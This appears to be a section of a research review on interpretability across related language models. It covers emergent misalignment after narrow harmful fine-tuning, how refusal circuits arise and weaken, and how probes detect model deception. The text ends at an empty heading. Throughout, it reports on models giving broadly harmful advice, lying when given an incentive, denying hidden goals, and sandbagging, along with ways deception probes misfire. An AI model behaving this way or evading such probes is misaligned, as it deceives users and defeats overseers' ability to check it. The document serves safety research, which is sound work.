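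### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have compared the internals of separately fine-tuned models most closely in work on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model harmful in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning an assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

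Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from several such models by subtracting average activations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that these directions were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Nadaf found much the same in the medical, financial and sports models, where the changes fine-tuning made to their activations scored 0.90 on a similarity index, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind.

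Soligo and colleagues called the shared direction "convergent", which is probably the wrong word in the evolutionary sense. The three models that Nadaf compared are all fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so they started with identical weights, axes and features. We would expect very similar directions if each round of training had strengthened something the models inherited, but they could also arise if each round had built the same new structure from the same starting weights. We can distinguish these histories by taking a measurement in the original model, but not by comparing its descendants.

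### A structure that was there before fine-tuning

Nadaf made such a measurement by having the original model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Only the description changed, so any difference in activations came from it. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each domain.

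The resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score about 0.0008. Random subspaces are a very weak baseline, however, and subspaces for writing style, such as formal or casual, overlapped even more across the domains, at 0.801. More usefully, about 82% of the structure common to the four persona subspaces lay outside the style subspace.

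Nadaf fixed the persona subspace before any harmful fine-tuning and then tested whether it mattered.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4%, depending on the dose |

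Adding a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. These results are better evidence of inheritance than any similarity among the fine-tuned models, because the structure was in their ancestor and could produce the behaviour there.

It is less clear what the removal took away. The model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have lost the capacity to play any bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, about 36% of the misalignment disappeared. Either the fine-tuned model had other ways to express the misalignment, or removal at that stage is a weaker intervention.

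The experiments cover one model. Nadaf cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt that removed a persona direction during fine-tuning at two other model sizes, and misalignment fell in both. But pushing the activations away from the direction, rather than removing it, raised misalignment from 24% to 51% in a model with 7 billion parameters.

The experiments also do not show where the subspace came from. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had been through post-training, and Nadaf did not examine its base model. The subspace had an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction for the model's assistant persona, so post-training might have created or refined the subspace. Removing only the part at right angles to the assistant direction still reduced misalignment to zero, but that part could also have come from post-training.

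Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a hint that some of the relevant structure is older. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they used a model's activations on a question before harmful fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards. Activations from the assistant and from the pretrained model it was built on each explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions. However, the activations may only reflect a question's topic, and some topics leave more room for a harmful answer. Repeating Nadaf's procedure on the base model would be a more direct test.

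### Three shared attention heads

A common direction could still come from different components in each model, so Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads that produce it. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on the medical, financial and sports data. They copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards misalignment. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the top five by this measure in all three models.

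If the rankings were random, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001. But random rankings are also a weak baseline, because some heads have a large effect on layer 23 whatever the training data and might rank highly after any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a model on harmless medical advice, and ranking its heads in the same way would help show whether this is the case.

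The heads affect behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers made much less difference. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

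Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. They measured how this changed the probability of fixed harmful answers in the target model. On average, the copied outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the target model's own outputs. This suggests that the heads have similar functions in all three models, but like the gene swap between flies and mice, it doesn't show how those functions arose.

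The position criterion is at its most reliable here, because head 1 of layer 21 in each fine-tuned model is a copy of the same ancestral head. It is less certain that training changed the heads themselves, because their outputs also depend on earlier layers and may only reflect changes there. The three runs also used the same random seed, which could have made them more alike than the data alone would. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that, because the runs share a starting model, they can't tell whether the pattern would recur in other architectures or in independent training runs.

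### A counterexample in Olmo

Models with a common ancestor can also become misaligned in different ways. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on several harmful datasets. The misalignment directions from the medical and financial versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for the medical version and one trained on insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.28%. Removing a random direction would be a useful further control, since any disturbance might affect the answers.

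The format of the training data explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code while keeping its content, and used both versions to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.46. The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice, so some of the similarity that Soligo and colleagues found may come from this shared format.

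Li and colleagues also reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a general evil persona. In their fine-tuned models, answers were more harmful the closer a question was to the training data in the original model's activations. Models they instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. These findings may be compatible with Nadaf's, though they seem to conflict, because Nadaf's subspace has several dimensions and can contain two directions at right angles. The Olmo result rules out only a single direction for all misalignment in that model. To test for a common subspace, a researcher could extract one from the original Olmo model by Nadaf's method and measure how much of each direction lies within it.

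### Homology, parallelism or convergence

The right term depends on the character. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the persona subspace is the best candidate for homology, because it existed in the common ancestor and the fine-tuned models inherited it. The shift towards misalignment arose later. The ancestor gave no misaligned answers in Nadaf's tests, and each fine-tuned model acquired the behaviour in its own training. If they all acquired it through the inherited subspace, the shift is an example of parallelism, like the separate deletions near *pitx1* in sticklebacks. Nadaf's removal and addition experiments support this for one fine-tuning recipe, but for the other fine-tuned models the main evidence is that their activations are similar.

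The three heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also fit parallelism, but the evidence is weaker. The heads are homologous because each fine-tuned model has a copy of them. The experiments traced the heads' outputs and not the weights that changed, so it is still uncertain whether separate rounds of training altered the same part.

The Olmo result is harder to classify because the two criteria that Scossa and colleagues describe give different answers. The medical and insecure-code models started from the same ancestral state, which would make their misalignment parallel. But they appear to produce it by different mechanisms, which would make it convergent. Jiang and colleagues use a third term, "function-only convergence", for lineages that reach the same result with different gene activity, even from a common starting point. That term fits this case well, unless the two directions turn out to belong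 to one inherited subspace.

None of these comparisons clearly shows convergence between unrelated models. Li and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, so the behaviour can arise in networks with separate pretraining. But they compared misalignment directions only between fine-tuned versions of the same model. The other emergent misalignment studies described here don't compare these directions across independently pretrained models either.

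The ideal experiment would use several models with the same architecture and training recipe but different random starts, and fine-tune each on the same harmful data. The nine Pythia-70m models meet the first requirement but are probably too small to give coherent misaligned answers. Before the harmful fine-tuning, a researcher would fit a rotation between each pair of models on ordinary text, so that misalignment could not influence the fit. After fine-tuning, the researcher would extract the misalignment directions, apply the rotations and measure the cosines between them. Directions for unrelated properties would show how much agreement the rotation produces on its own, and untrained networks would show how much comes from the architecture.

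If the directions agreed as closely across independent models as they do across fine-tuned versions of one model, pretraining would seem to produce the same structure repeatedly, and a high cosine between sibling models would be weak evidence of inheritance. If independent models agreed much less, the similarity between siblings would likely come from their shared starting weights. Differences in format could hide a match, so the experiment should include both advice and code.

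## What the evidence shows about the origin of refusal

In the work on emergent misalignment, sibling models seem to have inherited one part of a mechanism and acquired the rest separately. Refusal may well have a similar history, and its ancestors are easier to study because many developers release the base model along with the assistant. Access to the base model matters because researchers can infer almost nothing about a missing one from assistants with similar safety training.

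### Three characters instead of one

Refusing a harmful request takes at least three steps. The model detects the harm, the detection changes what it prepares to do, and it produces words such as "I can't help with that". A model may be capable of one step without the others. A base model, for instance, was trained on text containing many refusals and can continue a story that contains one. This is a reason to treat the steps as separate characters, each with its own test.

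| Character | Possible test | Where to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harm | Does a probe separate harmful from harmless requests? | Last token of the request |
| Linking detection to refusal | Does the separation carry over to the point where the answer begins, and does changing it change whether the model refuses? | Last token of the chat template |
| Producing the words | How probable are openings such as "I cannot"? | First token of the answer |

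The chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Its last token is the last one the model processes before it answers.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, with the refusal direction, taken from the template, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The two directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and differed most between layers 20 and 28. A direction taken from the middle of this model could therefore mix two characters.

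Cao and colleagues' probes also behaved differently at the two positions. On harmless requests written to sound harmful, which assistants often refuse by mistake, the probe at the template's last token flagged 47% to 83%, depending on the model, while the probe at the end of the request flagged 1% to 6%. Part of the gap arises because the request probe was less likely to flag unfamiliar prompts in general, and it caught only 27% to 51% of the truly harmful ones. Even so, the template probe seems to track the model's tendency to refuse more closely than the content of the request.

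*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes Codestral-Mamba-7B, a non-transformer model for writing code that appears to represent harm but rarely refuses. A probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an average AUC of 0.98 across the model's layers. Amplifying the model's refusal direction garbled its output before it produced any refusals. The probe may partly respond to vocabulary, but the model clearly carries information about harm that it hardly uses to refuse.

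### One direction or several

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, and these different kinds of refusal may be separate characters. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal in the assistant version of Gemma 2 9B. Cosine similarities were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs of directions were almost at right angles. Grouping the directions by similarity gave one cluster for safety and content policy and another for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The branches of the resulting diagram show similarity rather than descent, although it looks like a family tree.

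Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more and increased mistaken refusals by about the same amount. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusals, for instance whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the prompts more tightly. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and form. In each set, one prompt asked for something the model could not know, one asked for something unsafe, and the other two were answerable versions of these. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. These values are higher than is typical for the 11 varieties, probably because of the matched prompts and the choice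 of layer.

A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

The results of both studies are consistent with a common refusal mechanism plus more specialised parts. Both studies examined fully trained assistants, so their results don't show when either component arose, and the common mechanism isn't necessarily older. Tracing the components through a lineage would require a separate character for each kind of refusal. Nearly all the evidence on origins concerns refusals of harmful requests.

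### Harm detection before post-training

The best evidence that the characters have different origins comes from Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They compared 18 base models with their assistant versions, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They fitted probes for harm on what each attention block and MLP added to the residual stream. To measure support for refusal, they applied the model's final readout to the stream at intermediate points and calculated

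S(h) = log Σ exp z_r(h) − log Σ exp z_c(h)

where z is the score that the readout gives a token, the first sum covers words typical of refusals, and the second covers words typical of compliance. The change in S across a block shows how much support for refusal the block wrote. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the average change on harmless requests from the average change on harmful ones. If an MLP raises S by 2.0 on harmful requests and by 0.5 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 1.5.

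The probes could already detect harm in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this detection. Harm-selective writing changed much more. The total written by the MLPs rose in all 18 pairs, while the total written by the attention blocks rose in 12.

| Measure | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| MLP writing against refusal, relative to writing for it | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| MLP writing of refusal words, relative to matched control words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
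| The same ratio for attention blocks | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of MLP writing for refusal in the last quarter of the layers | 23% | 64% |

With a ratio of 1.10, the base models' MLPs favoured refusal words only slightly more than control words. Post-training therefore seems to have built or greatly strengthened the route from harm to refusal, using an existing sensitivity to harm. An experiment supports such a route: changing the output of early attention blocks shifted the final refusal score, and restoring the original updates of later MLPs undid much more of that shift than restoring those of later attention blocks.

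The comparison has weaknesses. Weng and colleagues measured base models at the last input token but assistants at the end of the chat template. When they gave six pairs the same input and measured at the same position, MLP writing still increased in all six, but its distribution across layers varied. The score also depends on a list of words, so it could miss a base model that refuses in other words.

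The base models may also be responding to alarming words rather than to harm. Tsatsos's probes for unsafe prompts also flagged harmless prompts that contained such words, and probes on base models could easily do the same. These results don't contradict Anthropic's proposal that fine-tuning assembles a general harmful-request feature, because a probe can combine many specific features by itself.

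### Looking backwards and looking forwards

Two papers seem to disagree about whether the refusal direction itself is inherited. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that base models' activations expressed the refusal directions of chat models about as strongly as the chat models' own activations did. They inferred that safety training had reused something already present. A year later, Du and colleagues extracted a new direction from each base model and compared it with those of its descendants. The base direction had a very low cosine similarity with the later ones and usually transferred poorly.

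Both can be right, because the first method projects a later direction backwards and the second extracts an earlier one. Suppose that activations have three coordinates, for harm, preparation to refuse and an irrelevant difference in wording. In an invented chat model, harmful requests differ from harmless ones by (3, 4, 0), and in its base model by (3, 0, 6). The cosine between the two directions is

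9 / (5 × 6.71) ≈ 0.27

so a researcher who extracts both would conclude that they are different. But when projected onto the chat model's direction, harmful requests in the base model still lie 9/5 = 1.8 units beyond the harmless ones. The direction seems to be present already, because the models share the coordinate for harm. Neither measurement would reveal that only one of the chat model's two components was inherited.

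Backward projection overstates inheritance, because any shared component can separate the requests. Comparing extracted directions understates it, because their cosine similarity is lowered by any other difference between the two sets of requests.

The choice of token position also makes the comparison harder. In 9 of the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the chosen direction came from the template's last token. In three others, including Llama 3 8B, it came from five tokens before the answer, immediately after the request. For the Llama 3.1 family, Du and colleagues took the assistant's direction from the last token but the base model's from the fourth-last, which in their prompt format is probably the end of the request. They may therefore have compared the base model's harm detection with the assistant's preparation to refuse. Position can't fully explain the poor transfer,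 because their Gemma directions also transferred poorly even though both came from the last token.

### Where the base direction worked

Du and colleagues also tested the effect of adding each model's own direction or the base model's. The table shows how many harmless requests each model then refused.

| Model | No direction added | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
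| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 2% | 75% | 9% |

Transfer was weak in all but one of the four models. A different model was the exception in tests of whether refusal depends on the base direction. That direction had little effect in either Llama model or in Gemma, but in the small Qwen model it had almost as much effect as the model's own direction.

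The base version of Llama also responded to its own direction, refusing 59% of harmless requests instead of 1%. It must therefore have had some route from its activations to the words of a refusal before any post-training. According to Du and colleagues, *Base LLMs Refuse Too* showed that the refusal directions of chat models also work in their base models, which supports the same conclusion. The third character, producing the words, therefore seems to predate post-training in some families, perhaps along with a weak version of the link. Text from earlier assistants in the pretraining data could explain this.

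The Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning that Du and colleagues used is the Tülu 3 version, which other developers trained separately from the same base as the Instruct model. The two models are therefore siblings, although Du and colleagues treat the first as an intermediate stage on the way to the second. The Tülu direction made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the base direction. Two separate rounds of training thus appear to have produced nearly interchangeable directions that the base model did not have in the same form. This looks like parallelism, although similar refusals in the two sets of training data could have made the results more alike.

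As one explanation, Du and colleagues suggest that later preference training made the Instruct model less responsive to the base direction. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of that training, because the models are siblings whose supervised training also differed.

### Refusal across the OLMo checkpoints

The checkpoints available for OLMo 2 1B form a real series of ancestors and descendants. Labunets used 60 harmful prompts to estimate a refusal direction at every layer of five checkpoints: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training, and two from later reinforcement learning. He then measured how much each checkpoint's refusals depended on its direction.

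The refusal direction had a negligible effect in the base model, a clear effect after supervised fine-tuning, and a larger one in the three later checkpoints. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, each checkpoint's direction was closely aligned with the final one. The later training stages appear to have kept the direction while making refusal depend on it more.

The result for the OLMo base model is limited evidence because that checkpoint rarely refused, so removing the direction could hardly reduce its refusals, whatever role the direction played. In the base version of Llama 3.1, removing the direction changed refusals of harmful requests by only 4 percentage points, but adding it raised refusals of harmless requests by 58 points. Adding the direction to the OLMo base model would therefore be a fairer test for a dormant mechanism.

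Labunets also investigated why supervised fine-tuning would produce this direction. For harmful prompts, he calculated how a small training step on the first token of the answer would shift the model's activations. Steps that made a refusal more likely moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards other text moved them the opposite way. The match was only partial. At layer 7, the main axis of the shifts had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

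The wording of the training data may help to explain why refusal so often has a single dominant direction. Labunets measures how spread out the openings are by their stable rank, which is

1 / f

where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", and 4 if the most common opening accounts for exactly a quarter of them. When Labunets fine-tuned the finished assistant to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, more varied openings spread the refusal-related activations over more directions. These experiments started from a model that could already refuse, so they show how training can shape the mechanism but not how it first arose.

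Preference training can also weaken refusal. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a public dataset and found that its safety score was lower after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Some of the preference data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The larger effect in the later OLMo checkpoints may therefore depend as much on the training data as on the type of training.

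Supervised fine-tuning is the earliest stage at which OLMo 2 1B had a refusal direction with a demonstrated effect. This doesn't show that fine-tuning created the direction. Labunets points out that the checkpoints differ in data, objective and length of training, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### Three kinds of training from one base

If post-training builds the link, different ways of training the same base model might build it differently. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training on examples that included reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a form of preference training.

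In all three families, the refusal directions moved away from the base model's and from one another. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO stayed closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In the late layers of Gemma, the cosine similarity between those two fell only from 0.80 to 0.72. The components behind refusal also differed. After ordinary fine-tuning of Llama, the component with the largest effect was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which supported refusal.

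Harm information seemed to have an effect from the first layer in every case except the Gemma model trained with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had already learned the concept of harm in pretraining, which fits the results of Weng and colleagues. But an effect in the first layer is weak evidence for a concept, because that layer has processed little beyond the individual words.

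Refusal arose in parallel in these siblings in the evolutionary sense that they started from a common ancestral state. Part of it may be convergent when judged by mechanism, because the three methods relied on different components. This is compatible with the interchangeable directions of Tülu and Llama Instruct, since different components can produce directions with similar effects.

The methods also differed in more than their objective. ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the others used 20,000, and the resulting models differed greatly in how well they refused. On one set of attacks, the Llama models gave harmful answers 34.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. Some of the divergence between directions may reflect these differences in how well the models refuse. Repeating each method with another random seed would show how much of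 the divergence arises by chance.

### What 138 fine-tuned models kept and lost

Losses can also show whether two characters are separate, because inherited parts that form a single unit should disappear together. Cao and colleagues followed eight chat models from five families through 138 rounds of fine-tuning on harmless data. LoRA was used in 120 of the rounds, and the other 18 updated all the weights. The data were three sets of general instructions and answers, one set of maths problems and one set of medical exam questions.

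Refusal counted as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. The general instructions caused most of the weakening. The maths problems and exam questions mostly did not weaken refusal, although the maths problems did in OLMo 2 13B.

AUC was close to 1 almost everywhere, so Cao and colleagues used a more sensitive measure of how far apart the two kinds of request were:

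d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

Retention is d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the original, so a value of 1 means no change. The table gives medians.

| Probe | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
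| Refitted to each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen, for length of request (control) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the frozen probe kept 97% to 113% of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests in every model. In models where refusal had weakened, activations at this position had moved by a median of about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the harm distinction remained intact. At the template's last token, activations for harmful requests moved towards those for harmless requests, which stayed where they were.

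Models that drifted more also showed a larger rise in harmful compliance. Across all 138 models, the correlation between that rise and the retained separation was −0.87. The pattern also held for individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the original model's harmless average and 1 is its harmful average, the requests that a weakened model complied with had a median position of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. Those it complied with were still at 0.95 at the end of the request.

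The most natural reading is that fine-tuning damaged the link between harm detection and refusal but left harm detection, the older character, largely in place. The refitted probe partly supports this reading. It recovered only some of the lost separation, so the information at the template had partly changed form and partly weakened. The control for request length shows that fine-tuning disturbs this position in general, but the readout of harm followed refusal much more closely than the readout of length did.

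Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and their measurements allow another interpretation. The model computes the first word of its answer at the template's last token, so a model about to comply might have different activations there simply because it is about to write different words. In that case, the probe would be detecting the third character instead of the second.

Two details make this less likely. The models with weakened refusal began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, well before the final readout. The change also came early in training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had fallen to 0.50 by step 25 of 200, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

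Harm detection is also preserved less completely than the headline result implies. On requests from sources the probe had never seen, retention at the end of the request fell to 0.84 where refusal had weakened. The near-perfect results on the main test set are partly due to differences between the sources of harmful and harmless requests.

We can call harm detection the older character only by combining two studies, because Cao and colleagues started from finished assistants. Weng and colleagues measured base models from three of the same five families, but not from OLMo or Ministral. It is also unclear whether the weakened models have returned to their ancestors' state, which biologists would call a reversal, or reached a new one. The link had not vanished, since the frozen probe at the template's last token still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUC of at least 0.981.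 Running the same probes on each base model, with the same template, would show how far the weakened models had moved back towards the ancestral state.

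## What can be traced for deception

Deception is harder to recognise than refusal, which researchers can see and count in a model's answers. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true and on the answer's purpose, and the answer itself may show neither.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. In everyday usage, lying usually also requires an intention to deceive. Even without that requirement, the definition is hard to apply to a language model. If someone fine-tunes a model to call the sky green, the model may now represent the sky as green, or it may have learned to produce the phrase automatically. It is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour.

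### Four characters instead of one

A deception detector may respond to a false statement, a statement the model represents as false, a role the model is playing, or an attempt to mislead for some purpose. These often occur together, but four test situations separate them.

| Situation | False statement | Represented as false | Playing a role | Misleading for a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a date wrong | Yes | No | No | No |
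| Voicing a liar in a user's story | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Leaving out a fact to win a sale | No | No | No | Yes |
| Denying a hidden goal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each column has a different pattern, so a researcher can tell which character a detector follows by running it in all four situations. The word "usually" is needed because a role may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, as Cooney and colleagues note.

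The four characters could easily have different histories. A base model trained on fiction can presumably write a liar's dialogue before any post-training, whereas a hidden goal might come from a single round of fine-tuning.

### Lying on instruction

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, looked for the layers where an instruction to lie changes a model's activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to label "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, another was neutral, and a third called the model dishonest and told it to answer incorrectly. At each layer, Long and colleagues converted the activations into sparse-autoencoder entries, averaged them for each prompt and compared the averages. One of their measures was

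overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of entries active under two prompts.

In Llama, the honest and neutral prompts had an overlap above 0.80 at every layer. The deceptive prompt produced a much larger shift, mainly between layers 10 and 16 of 32. In Gemma, the largest shifts fell between layers 16 and 32 of 42, peaking around layer 21. The paper's abstract places the shifts in "early-to-mid layers", which describes Llama better than Gemma.

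It is unclear how much of this shift is deception. On the two most varied sets of statements, Gemma still answered correctly about 43% of the time when told to deceive, compared with about 80% when told to be honest, so the averages for the deceptive prompt include many correct answers. The shift could reflect the instruction or the assigned role as well as the false answer, and Long and colleagues ran no causal tests. A user who asks for a wrong answer isn't misled by getting one, so the experiment also doesn't test attempts to mislead the user, which are what make deception a safety problem.

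*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with a more realistic kind, in which the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive. Another model judged which of the uninstructed answers were deceptive. The table shows how well probes at layer 35 distinguished deceptive answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance. For the last row, Luikham trained the probe at the end of the prompt, which worked best.

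| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

Instructed and spontaneous deception have something in common. The cosine between their directions was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, against about 0.01 by chance. But when the probes had to classify the type of deception as well as detect it, those trained on instructed examples correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

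Directions computed at the last token of the prompt were the most effective at making the model deceive. The direction for instructed deception raised the average fabrication score in the spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100. Yet a probe at the same token barely predicted whether the model would deceive spontaneously (0.53). Researchers might therefore infer different histories for deception depending on whether they traced the signal a probe can read or the direction that causes the behavior. The results cover one model and two types of deception.

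### Probes that detect the wrong thing

Many deception probes are trained on pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a high score on such data can be misleading. Its best probe reached an AUC of 0.992 on a test set called AI Liar, but the honest and deceptive examples in that set differ only in the system prompt and have identical answers, so a probe can do well by detecting the instruction. On a role-playing set, where the answers themselves differ, the best score was 0.706. The lower score may also be related to model size, since an earlier probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.964 on the role-playing set.

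*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results raised it by 0.108, which is an upper limit on the gain. Still, the difference suggests that "deception" covers several characters, much as refusal does.

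These characters may still share a component. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a few of the main directions of variation in the training activations. With the right directions, the probes did nearly as well on new kinds of deception as probes trained on those kinds. Choosing those directions is difficult. When a language model chose them from examples, the probes closed 78% of the gap on a set about insider trading but only 25% on one about sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The directions that carried over seemed more abstract than those the original probes used, so they may be better candidates for tracing.

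More access to a model's internals doesn't reliably improve lie detection. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to more layers did not always help the detectors catch kinds of lie that were missing from the training data, but making the detector larger did help.

### An inherited truth direction

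The best evidence of inheritance comes from truthfulness probes. Du and colleagues fitted probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to the same two post-trained models they used to study refusal. Across six sets of statements, the base model's probe scored from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher than the post-trained model's own probe.

They also used the directions to change the models' answers. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For a false statement, the effect of steering is

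(D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before)

or the share of the possible shift towards "TRUE" that the steering achieved. If D rises from −0.80 to 0.82, the effect is 1.62 / 1.80 = 0.90. On statements about cities, the base model's direction had an average effect of 0.90 in the Instruct model, whose own direction had 0.88. The two directions differed by at most 0.04 on any set, and Mistral 7B gave similar results.

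This doesn't show that a deception feature was inherited. A model needs to represent the truth to answer honestly as well as to lie, so the truth direction is more like harm detection than refusal. Deception would also need a mechanism that turns this representation into a misleading answer, which Du and colleagues did not look for.

The direction may partly represent the answer the model is about to give, rather than only whether the statement is true. The prompts taught the models by example to answer "TRUE" to true statements, and Du and colleagues measured the activations just before the answer.

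Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how much this ambiguity can matter. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be reading either. With rivals they are always opposite, and therefore

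AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to lie to rivals. The truth was clearly still available in the model after training, since a truth probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUC of 1.000. A probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, which on its own could suggest that training had made the model hide the truth. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and it may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt.

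In the same study, Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. If these results had come from 14 checkpoints, the refitted probes would have suggested that the model repeatedly lost and regained its representation of the truth. Fitting probes on both honest and deceptive examples, and reporting a frozen probe alongside the refitted ones, would reduce the risk of this error when comparing checkpoints.

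### Transfer between models

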